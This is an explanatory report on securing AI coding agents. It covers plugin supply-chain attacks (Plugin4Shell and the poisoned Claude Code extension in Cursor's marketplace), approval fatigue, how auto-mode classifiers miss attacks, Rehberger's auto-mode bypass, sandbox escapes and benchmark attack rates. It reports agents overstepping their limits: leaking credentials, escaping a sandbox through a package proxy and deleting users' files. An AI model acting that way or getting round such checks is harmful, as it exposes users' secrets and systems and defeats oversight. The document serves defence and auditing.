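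The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot does not work with plugins stored on GitHub, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes. It still works with plugins on Bitbucket, another code host, and on servers that companies run themselves, as AIR told Help Net Security for *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. AIR's claim that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in a major coding agent is exposed is therefore too broad. A marketplace could protect many of its users by accepting only plugins on GitHub, but AIR objects that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI users.

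AIR notified the vendors in June and published its findings on September 17. Their responses, as of September 21, were very different:

- Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179.
- OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.
- Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot.
- Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. It advised users to move to Antigravity, which does not have the pinning system that the attack exploits.

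Moving to Antigravity avoids this flaw, but owners still need a way to check which version of a plugin they are running. People who keep using Gemini CLI will remain exposed.

AIR built working exploits for all four agents, but the repository takeovers and the fake skill come from separate research. The evidence therefore shows that each part of the attack is feasible, not that anyone has carried out all of it. AIR still calls the full attack "proven end to end", arguing that repository takeovers happen and that Plugin4Shell defeats the defence against them. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because Cline's users received a tampered release in February.

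### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On October 29, 2026, an attacker replaced the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious version, without breaking into Anthropic. The extension lets people use Claude Code inside an editor. Cursor's *Security notice* says the malicious version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users.

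Cursor published its explanation on November 13, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). The attack had begun at another company, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises how it developed:

1. Fireworks AI, which runs models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it.
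2. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these contained unredacted credentials.
3. The credentials opened several of Cursor's business tools, which held archived code, support data and more credentials.
4. With a stolen internal credential, the attacker placed the modified extension in the marketplace.

In the last step, the attacker bypassed the normal publishing process and put the files "directly on the cache" that serves the marketplace, according to Cursor (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Reviewing the extension's source code or new marketplace submissions would not have revealed the change.

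Cursor noticed the intrusion, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials. But the attackers already had a credential that could publish extensions, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains. Cline had left a similar gap in February, when its attempt to cancel a token failed.

The second step shows why storing agent transcripts is risky. If the repository agent opens the configuration file while fixing a bug, the database password enters the context and may end up in the session log. An attacker who obtains that log can then read the password without having to trick the agent.

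The macOS security firm Phorion analysed the malicious extension and found that its code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the extension's normal start-up, so the user didn't have to open Claude Code or type a prompt. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine, opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and arranged to restart after a reboot. It also sent the attacker details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. The names would help the attacker decide which victims to pursue.

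Much of this failed. The attacker could log in only if the machine's remote-login service was running, and on most machines the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. Phorion also found a faulty check that often made the code skip this step on a Mac. But its chief executive, Calum Hall, warns in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that the backdoor would work on any Mac where the user had already enabled remote login or did so later. Cursor has since had the attacker's server taken offline.

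Early reports disagreed about where the tampering happened. Phorion said it found the package on Open VSX. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was compromised, and Cursor's later finding about the cache supports him. Microsoft published its own analysis on October 30 and said Anthropic had confirmed that its systems were not breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

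Cursor's description of the affected versions changed too. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313. A revision the next day, which appears in the Japanese edition (Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*), added version 2.1.312 and more file hashes, and moved one of the original hashes from 2.1.313 to 2.1.312. A company that searched its machines for 2.1.313 on the first evening, found nothing and stopped looking could have missed an infected machine.

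Sharma points out that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." He would rather watch what an extension does, and argues that security software should catch a coding extension adding login keys within seconds.

### Tests for add-ons

The owner of the repository agent can begin by recording a hash of every file in each add-on during the review. After every installation or update, an automated check rehashes the files on disk and compares the results with the recorded hashes. The check can't rely on the version or commit that the harness reports, because under Plugin4Shell the harness reported the approved commit regardless of what it had installed.

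It is also safer to get the reference copy from the author's own release channel. If the owner had downloaded it from Cursor's marketplace on the morning of October 29, the comparison would have matched one tampered file with another. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* more broadly recommends verifying the build process, the marketplace and the update mechanism, since each affects what reaches the machine.

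The owner should also test the harness's own check by creating a harmless plugin whose contents don't match its pin and confirming that the harness refuses to install it. This test is worth repeating after every harness update, because a later release could bring the fault back.

When an add-on changes, someone has to read the differences between the versions, including those in the prose, because one new sentence in a skill can matter more than a hundred changed lines in its scripts. The reviewer should also check for changes to any outside page the skill tells the agent to read. The simplest policy is to copy such pages into the reviewed package and block the agent from fetching the originals.

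The owner can't hash the documentation server's files because the server runs on another company's machine. Instead, the harness can save the server's list of tools and their descriptions, check for changes at the start of each session and whenever the server sends a change notification, and block anything new until someone approves it. But the other company could change what a tool does without changing its description. To detect this, the owner can send the server a fixed set of queries on a schedule and check the answers for unexpected instructions. Even if these tests find nothing, the server could still respond differently to real queries.

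Installing each new version on a disposable machine can reveal behavior that a code reviewer missed. The tester records every network connection and any changes to files, start-up programs and login keys. Recording has to start before installation, because the code in the October extension ran before the user could give the agent a task. The tester should discard the machine afterward, because uninstalling that extension left its background scripts running.

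These tests are useful only if they finish before the new version reaches the working agent, so the owner has to turn off automatic updates for add-ons. Even a one-day delay after release would have protected a company from the October extension, because Cursor removed it within about 11 hours. A delay helps only if someone else discovers the problem in that time, and the skills that Zenity found show that attackers are willing to wait much longer than a day.

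Delaying updates can also be risky, because some repair security flaws. Claude Code users needed version 2.1.179 to be safe from Plugin4Shell, and testing it for a week first would have left them exposed for another week. The owner therefore needs a way to approve security fixes to the harness faster than a new version of a skill that writes pull-request descriptions. A change of maintainer should also trigger a new review, even if the files are the same, because the new maintainer will control the next update.

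## Permissions, automatic approval and sandboxes

An agent's owner can stop a harmful action in three ways. A person can refuse to approve it, a rule or a second model can classify it as unsafe, or the operating system can block it. Only the operating system's limits still hold when the people and models involved all misclassify the action, but they are also the hardest to set up without obstructing the agent's legitimate work.

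### Approval by a person

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. A developer who gets such a request sees the proposed command and may know things that aren't in the agent's context, such as that a database with "test" in its name holds real customers' orders. But the request doesn't show what else the command will start.

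Users' attention is the larger problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of requests and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back when they have something worth reading.

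The best evidence on how often people refuse dangerous permission requests comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor gave them coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a live database might refuse more often. The decline over a session probably carries over to real work, where people also get tired.

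Users also find ways around permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any code in a given programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Sometimes the request for approval comes too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks in which a project's files ran code before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads the settings in those files only after the user has answered.

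An attacker can also trick a user into running a malicious prompt. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions, and the employee ran it. The prompt included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user.

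### Approval by a rule or a model

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, software makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a design in which fixed rules first allow read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. A second model, the classifier, decides whether to block shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool output because planted instructions usually arrive there. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't request this. A separate probe scans tool output and adds a warning to the agent's context when something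 looks like an injection.

A drawback of this design is that the classifier may lack evidence it needs. When the agent wants to cancel a job on a shared computer, the only proof that the job belongs to the user may be in tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full classifier missed 5.7%.

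In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

Auto mode causes the user little inconvenience, since a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and if nobody is there to answer, it stops.

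Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, and it blocked 937 (89%). The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having a tired reviewer check the commands auto mode allowed would have stopped very few more.

### Limits set by the operating system

A sandbox checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection, including attempts by programs that an approved command starts. Claude Code's sandbox allows writing inside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in) and denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, so the stricter control also interrupted users less. That holds for work within the sandbox's limits, but a new tool or network address requires new configuration.

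The operating system can detect where data is going but not whether the user wants it sent there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to those servers, into an attacker's account. The network filter worked as designed and allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry a key other than the user's, and it recommends treating each allowed domain as permission to use everything that domain offers.

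The parts of a runtime that stay outside the sandbox create other weaknesses. In Claude Code, an outside process decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can let a command run outside it. Cowork at first had no such process. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop and any local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because the whole product had been unusable when the machine failed to start. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, reported in July that trusted programs outside a sandbox can act on what an agent writes inside it.

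Isolation can also keep defenders from seeing what an agent does. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterward, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six more.

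| Control | Status | Damage it prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good addresses | Mandatory | Theft of data, and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Code that survives the session, or that runs outside the sandbox when the user next opens a terminal |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hijacking of automatic scripts, skills and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox |
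| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Exploration of the machine and theft of what is on it |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Harm from automatic scripts and server start-up commands |
| Run the sandbox in a virtual machine | Recommended | Escape through a flaw in the operating system's kernel |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Reuse of one approval for a later, harmful action |
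| Keep secrets out of the agent's environment | Recommended | Theft of credentials the agent never needed to see |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A growing store of code and secrets for an intruder to find |

The rule on configuration files is the strictest. NVIDIA would not let the agent change them even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them by hand. The operating system also has to enforce the block. In NVIDIA's own attack on Codex, a malicious library wrote the new AGENTS.md during a build, so a harness that checked only the agent's edits would have missed it.

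For everything else, NVIDIA suggests tiers of permissions. The company using the agent draws up a list of forbidden files that no user can override. The agent works freely inside its workspace, except on the configuration files, and may perform a few named operations elsewhere. Any other action needs case-by-case approval. If the company writes the tiers well, approval requests should be rare enough for people to read them.

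NVIDIA's guidance doesn't cover harm from the agent's own output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, an agent writes an attacker's signing key into the source code. This violates none of the nine controls, because editing source code is the agent's job. A reviewer has to read the change to catch the key.

### How harmless permissions combine

People usually grant permissions one at a time, and each can look reasonable even when the combination is unsafe. The invented repository agent has to read its working copy to fix bugs, and reading a file doesn't send it anywhere. The agent also has to open pull requests, which can't leak secrets if it has no access to any. But the working copy includes the database password, so an agent with both permissions can leak the password in a pull request, as in the example of the altered marketplace skill.

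A classifier may not block the pull request. Auto mode now checks whether a pull request's destination is public, private or trusted. This repository is private, so the destination looks acceptable, even though a contractor who works on the website has no reason to know the database password.

The same agent has a worse combination of permissions. It may edit files and run the tests without asking, while any other shell command needs a developer's approval. Because tests are programs, the agent can put any command in a test file and run it without approval. The test can use anything the shell can use, including the token for opening pull requests, so the approval rule protects much less than the company thinks.

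The network list has a similar hole. The company allowed the package registry so the agent could download libraries, but many registries also let anyone with an account upload. A program carrying an attacker's key might be able to publish the company's source code there, much as the documents left Cowork. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that an OpenAI model once escaped its sandbox through a package proxy, one of the few connections it was allowed.

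The agent has about eight permissions: reading files, editing them, running tests, using each of the two MCP servers, reaching each of the two network addresses, and opening pull requests. That makes 28 pairs, and some leaks need three permissions. Starting from what needs protecting is easier than checking every combination. For the password, the owner lists everything that can read it, then everywhere each of those can send data. The destinations include pull requests, comments that customers see, search queries to the outside firm, and both network addresses.

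Starting from the password also shows which repair closes the most routes. The company could give the tests a throwaway database whose password is worthless, and take the real password off the machine. That would close every route for the password, whereas requiring approval for customer comments would close only one. To protect the source code as well, the company could run the tests in a separate sandbox with no token and no network, and put a download-only proxy in front of the registry.

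### Attacks on automatic approval

On July 8, 2026, the AI Now Institute published an attack that ran malicious code on a user's machine when the user asked Claude Code or Codex to check third-party code for security problems. Both agents were in modes that approve commands automatically, and the attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. This proof of concept shows that the attack can work but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The researchers told both companies, although neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of finding.

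*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run his code in auto mode with Opus 5, and that he claims the attack works 80% of the time. The 80% is the best of three results from very small samples. Crosley gives the results as three of five runs, three of five and four of five, or ten of 15 in total. Rehberger warns against reading them as a general success rate.

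In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier can label stopping a program as destructive, so an owner can't count on a compromised agent to clean up after itself.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network limits. Rehberger thinks this is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic advertised auto mode a few weeks earlier, when it reported that no prompt injection had succeeded in an outside evaluation. He has a point, because a user who had read only the announcement would reasonably expect more than a convenience feature.

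Two releases in early September tightened auto mode. It no longer approves attempts to fetch cloud credentials or get around network limits unless the owner has marked them as expected. It also asks before the first read outside the working folders. A new option for unattended machines refuses anything that would otherwise need a person's approval. The release notes contain no claim that any of these changes would have stopped Rehberger.

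### Classifiers or isolation

Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with what users do in practice, which is approve nearly everything. Besides running the experiment with the testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

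Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, and the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helps. The effect of automatic review is clearer in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review mode.

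Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He doubts that any classifier can stop an agent from installing a malicious package that the project's own instructions call for, and he wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. After Rehberger's attack, Willison agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

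The AI Now Institute advises against using agents at all in national security and critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks this goes too far. He blames a common setup that combines untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process, with only a classifier to guard it.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are considering different dangers. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns accidents and attacks that don't adapt to the target. That evidence is enough to justify choosing auto mode over clicking through permission requests when a developer is at the keyboard, working on familiar code, with no valuable credentials on the machine. Even then, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

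Attackers can keep trying to manipulate an unattended agent that reads strangers' text. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Anyone who can file bug reports can make 100 attempts. The case for isolation is much stronger for this kind of agent, and Anthropic's reply to Rehberger supports it.

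Isolation also limits damage when there is no attacker. According to a July 2026 statement that Willison quotes, GPT-5.6 most often deleted users' files by mistake when Codex ran with full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. A sandbox would have protected files outside the workspace.

A sandbox alone is not enough. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues, in an essay that Crosley discusses, that useful agents need information from outside, so something still has to judge what enters and leaves the sandbox. The repository agent would be safest with both strict limits on what it can reach and a classifier checking what it does within them. If the company has time for only one this month, it should start with the limits.

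### Boundary claims to test

Product documentation and company policies are full of statements about what an agent cannot do. A tester can turn each of these into an attempt to do it, using fake secrets and an address the tester controls, and then look for evidence outside the agent's own report. These are the claims most worth checking:

- **The agent can reach only the listed addresses.** The test has to cover programs that the agent starts, and DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS. Claude Code had a separate flaw that let a blocked domain through if someone wrote its name slightly differently.
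- **An allowed address serves only its intended purpose.** The tester tries to upload a harmless file with a key from a second account.
- **Nothing can write outside the workspace.** A link inside the workspace that points to a folder elsewhere should not get around this.
- **Nothing can change the configuration or instruction files.** A build script should fail at this just as the agent does.
- **A new repository runs no code until the user trusts it.** The tester opens one containing a harmless automatic script and declines the request for trust.
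- **One approval covers one action.** After approving a connection, the tester has the agent request a different one.
- **With no user present, the harness refuses whatever it would have asked about.** Otherwise, a setting that is safe on a developer's laptop may be unsafe in a build pipeline.
- **The owner can stop the agent's programs from outside.** Rehberger's runs show why this can't depend on the agent.

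The tester should run the whole list in every permission mode that people use. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A command that Claude Code blocked during a test in auto mode could then run without anyone having edited a file.

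## Why a one-time security audit goes out of date

Suppose an outside firm audits the example repository agent in March. The auditors plant instructions in 200 bug reports, one per run, and the agent never leaks the database password. In a separate test, they get it to close another customer's bug report. They also read the configuration and find that the repository's tests run with the token for opening pull requests. The company files the audit report and shows it to customers for the rest of the year.

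The 200 clean runs show only that those attacks failed against one *configuration snapshot*. A snapshot records the exact versions of the model, harness, prompts, add-ons, tools and permissions that a result applies to. *Configuration drift* is the growing difference between that snapshot and the agent people are using. Conventional software drifts too, but much of its behavior stays fixed until the owner releases new code. The repository agent can behave differently in April even if the company has released nothing.

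### What can change without a release

| Part | Who can change it | What this could mean for the repository agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's vendor | The default model becomes a newer one |
| System prompt | The harness's vendor | An update rewords the advice on sharing files |
| Instruction files | Anyone whose change gets merged | A developer adds a deployment command to AGENTS.md |
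| Skills | Each skill's author | The marketplace skill gains a new step |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server | The documentation server offers another tool |
| Permission grants | Users and the harness's vendor | A tired developer permanently allows a shell command |
| Connected data | Anyone who can write to a connected system | A colleague adds a payment key to the configuration file |
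| Known attacks | Researchers and criminals | Someone publishes a way around plugin pinning, as AIR did with Plugin4Shell |

A single harness update can change several parts of an agent at once. Claude Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's changelog for November 9, 2026, so a user who had chosen Fable without specifying a version would presumably get a new model with a routine update. A patch in August changed the agent's built-in guidance, including its advice on safe sharing, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.237* (2026), a third-party tracker.

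A vendor can change an agent's permission checks in one release and reverse the change in the next. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* reposts release notes in which Anthropic withdrew some of the shell permission changes it had made in version 2.1.232. The withdrawn changes affected a type of file link on Windows and commands that take their input from a file, and Anthropic planned to bring back a narrower version later. Test results for those cases from version 2.1.232 would have been out of date in 2.1.233.

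An update can also change which existing files an agent reads. On September 18, 2026, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. In October, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found 2,566 that had an AGENTS.md but no CLAUDE.md. Anyone who audited Claude Code on one of these repositories in August tested an agent that didn't load the file automatically. By October, the agent loaded it as guidance, even if the file hadn't changed.

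Small edits to an agent's instructions can have a large effect. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared old and new versions of real skills on 80 tasks that needed a rule the maintainers had added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the action the rule called for in 62% of tasks with the old version and 81% with the new one. An agent that follows a useful new line this readily may also follow a careless one, so an owner who has changed only the instructions can't assume that an earlier test result still applies.

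### How often the parts change

In a simple model with invented numbers, an agent has ten parts that each change independently, once every 60 days on average. Some part then changes every six days on average, and the chance that nothing has changed after *t* days is e^(−*t*/6), or about 31% after a week and 0.7% after 30 days.

Release rates suggest that 60 days is far too long for the harness. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted releases between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3 and Qwen Code 10.0, while Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8.

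These counts appear to include nightly and preview builds, which most people never install. Only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable versions. Even so, a stable version came out roughly every five days, so this component changed more often than all ten parts in the illustration combined.

Claude Code isn't in that study because its source code is closed, but its version numbers give a rough idea of how often it is updated. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) ends at version 2.1.113, and Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) reaches 2.1.269 on September 11. That is about one version number a day, although Anthropic may have skipped some.

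Skills and instruction files change less predictably. Wang and colleagues found that maintainers had revised at least 40% of the sampled skills. Among the revised skills, half of all new versions came within three days of the previous one, and 55% of the skills had gained or lost a rule or procedural step. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects with agent instructions had edited them after creating them. Most of these edits probably matter, since in *Agent READMEs* (2025), 92 of the 100 later changes examined in instruction files added, corrected or removed an instruction.

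Edits come in bursts, so short gaps between them don't mean that a file changes every few days all year. Some files hardly change at all. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), half of 155 AGENTS.md files had not changed since they were created, perhaps because many were still new.

The parts don't change independently either. Wang and colleagues found that 29% of the commits that revised a skill also changed the harness's configuration, compared with 10% of other commits. Much of that gap exists because skill revisions tend to be part of larger commits. Among commits of similar size in the same repository, the figures were 23.0% and 18.5%. When changes cluster like this, weeks with no changes are more common than the formula predicts. Clustering also makes it harder to tell which change caused a new failure.

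Owners can slow some of this down. Claude Code's standard installation updates itself in the background and follows the newest releases by default. Owners can instead choose Anthropic's stable channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions, or install through the package manager Homebrew, where installations don't update themselves. OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes an extended-stable channel that never updates automatically.

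Freezing the harness does not stop the items in the other rows of the table from changing. Even the model may change, because a vendor that hosts a model can alter it without telling users. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran their model on their own server to rule this out. A frozen harness also misses security fixes.

### How much a change can matter

Counting updates isn't enough to show that an audit has become wrong, because many updates probably don't affect security. Direct evidence would come from running the same attacks against successive versions of one runtime. The studies below come close to that in different ways.

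Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with an unchanged model, giving each the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The share of bugs fixed rose and fell without improving significantly overall, and later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every code change that the researchers linked to a decline had passed the project's automated checks. The tests measured usefulness and cost and included no attacks. But the parts of the agent most often linked to a decline, those that connect it to the model and manage the model's context, also determine how an attacker's text reaches the model.

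Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 bug-fixing tasks. With a short context, one configuration solved 43 tasks and the other 72, but with a long context they did about equally well. A tester who used only a long context would have concluded that the configuration hardly mattered.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a method for discovering new weaknesses, but for comparison it also reports tests of published attacks, run unchanged in Claude Code and Codex with three models. The clearest results come from DTap, a benchmark with simulated customer records, medical records, office workflows and file systems. In 47 of the 98 DTap attacks used, the attacker writes to the agent as its user. In the other 51, the attacker plants text for the agent to read. The table gives the attack success rate with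 one attempt per attack.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.06% | 16.33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.73% | 58.16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.12% | 36.73% |

With MiniMax-M2.7, 52 of 98 attacks succeeded in Claude Code and 16 in Codex. With Kimi-K2.6, 36 succeeded in Claude Code and 57 in Codex. An auditor who had tested only MiniMax-M2.7 would have recommended Codex, which was the more vulnerable choice for a company using Kimi-K2.6. With 98 attacks, chance can easily move a single rate by about ten points either way, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

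The averages across the models, 48.64% for Claude Code and 37.07% for Codex, hide the reversal. Kimi-K2.6 was more vulnerable in Codex on this benchmark but more vulnerable in Claude Code on AgentHazard, which spreads a harmful request over several user messages. There, 62.22% of attacks on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in Claude Code and 36.67% in Codex, again with one attempt per attack.

These numbers don't show which product is safer in normal use. None of the three models comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the results are weak evidence about Claude in Claude Code or GPT in Codex. Mao and colleagues also bypassed Claude Code's approval prompts so that it could run unattended. They had to connect the simulated tools to the two harnesses differently, which may explain some of the gap. Two separate products usually differ more than consecutive versions of one product, so most updates should have a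 smaller effect.

The comparison shows that a model's resistance score and a harness's score may not hold when the two are combined, although people commonly assume they will. If the company changes either one, it needs a new measurement.

### What a clean result allows

Even on the day an audit ends, 200 runs without a successful attack do not rule out a success rate high enough to matter. Suppose each run is independent and an attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding in each. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher *p* would make a clean result even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

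For 200 clean runs, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5%. The true rate could be much lower, but 200 runs are too few to establish that. If the true rate were 1.5%, an attacker who made 46 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would need 3,000 clean runs, all against the same snapshot.

Repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. If Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude in auto mode had been independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. For estimating how Claude would handle a new scenario, the sample size is closer to 72, which gives an upper bound of about 4%.

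The independence assumption fails more seriously when an attacker changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds. If the repository agent answers a planted instruction with a comment explaining why it won't share the configuration file, the attacker can use that comment to write a better bug report. The next attempt then has a different chance of success, which depends on what happened in the last one.

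The bound also covers only the average success rate across the auditors' collection of attacks, and an attacker needs just one that works. If one wording in a thousand always got the password out, auditors who picked 200 wordings at random would miss it 82% of the time. Their bound of 1.5% would be correct, since the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who kept searching until they found that wording could get the password every time.

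Auditors can also search adaptively, but the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply to those results either. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a tester that uses each result to choose its next attack. It found a higher rate of failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, for every target where they could compare the two. They warn that these rates don't estimate how often failures occur in real use, because the tester deliberately makes more attempts where it has already found weaknesses. An adaptive search that finds nothing is still reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the searcher's skill and the time spent, which no simple formula captures.

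### What audits are good for

A one-time audit is still worth paying for. Auditors can find many of the most serious faults without attacking the model, so the 200 runs may be the least valuable part of the March report.

ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes how a law firm assesses agents for its clients. Before any attack, the testers list the agent's tools, permissions and connections, and they often find that it can do more than its developers intended. They also commonly find safety rules that exist only in the prompt and credentials that programs can access but don't need. The firm is describing its own service and gives no counts, but the auditors found a similar fault with the pull-request token.

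An audit also helps determine who should fix each problem. ZwillGen separates conventional software vulnerabilities from unsafe model behavior, faults in how the parts work together, and product decisions that weaken security. No single engineer could fix every problem found in the March audit. The platform team can take the token away from the tests, but someone with authority over the product has to decide whether the agent should be able to close customers' reports. Nightly automated tests can detect that a report was closed, but they can't be used to determine who should make that decision.

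The company may also need an audit for legal or commercial reasons. ZwillGen reports on whether the system matches what the company has said about its security and whether the logs are good enough to investigate an incident. A customer's contract may require a dated report from an independent firm, which the company's own test results can't replace. Some laws also require audits. Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. This applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models, not to every company that runs a coding agent.

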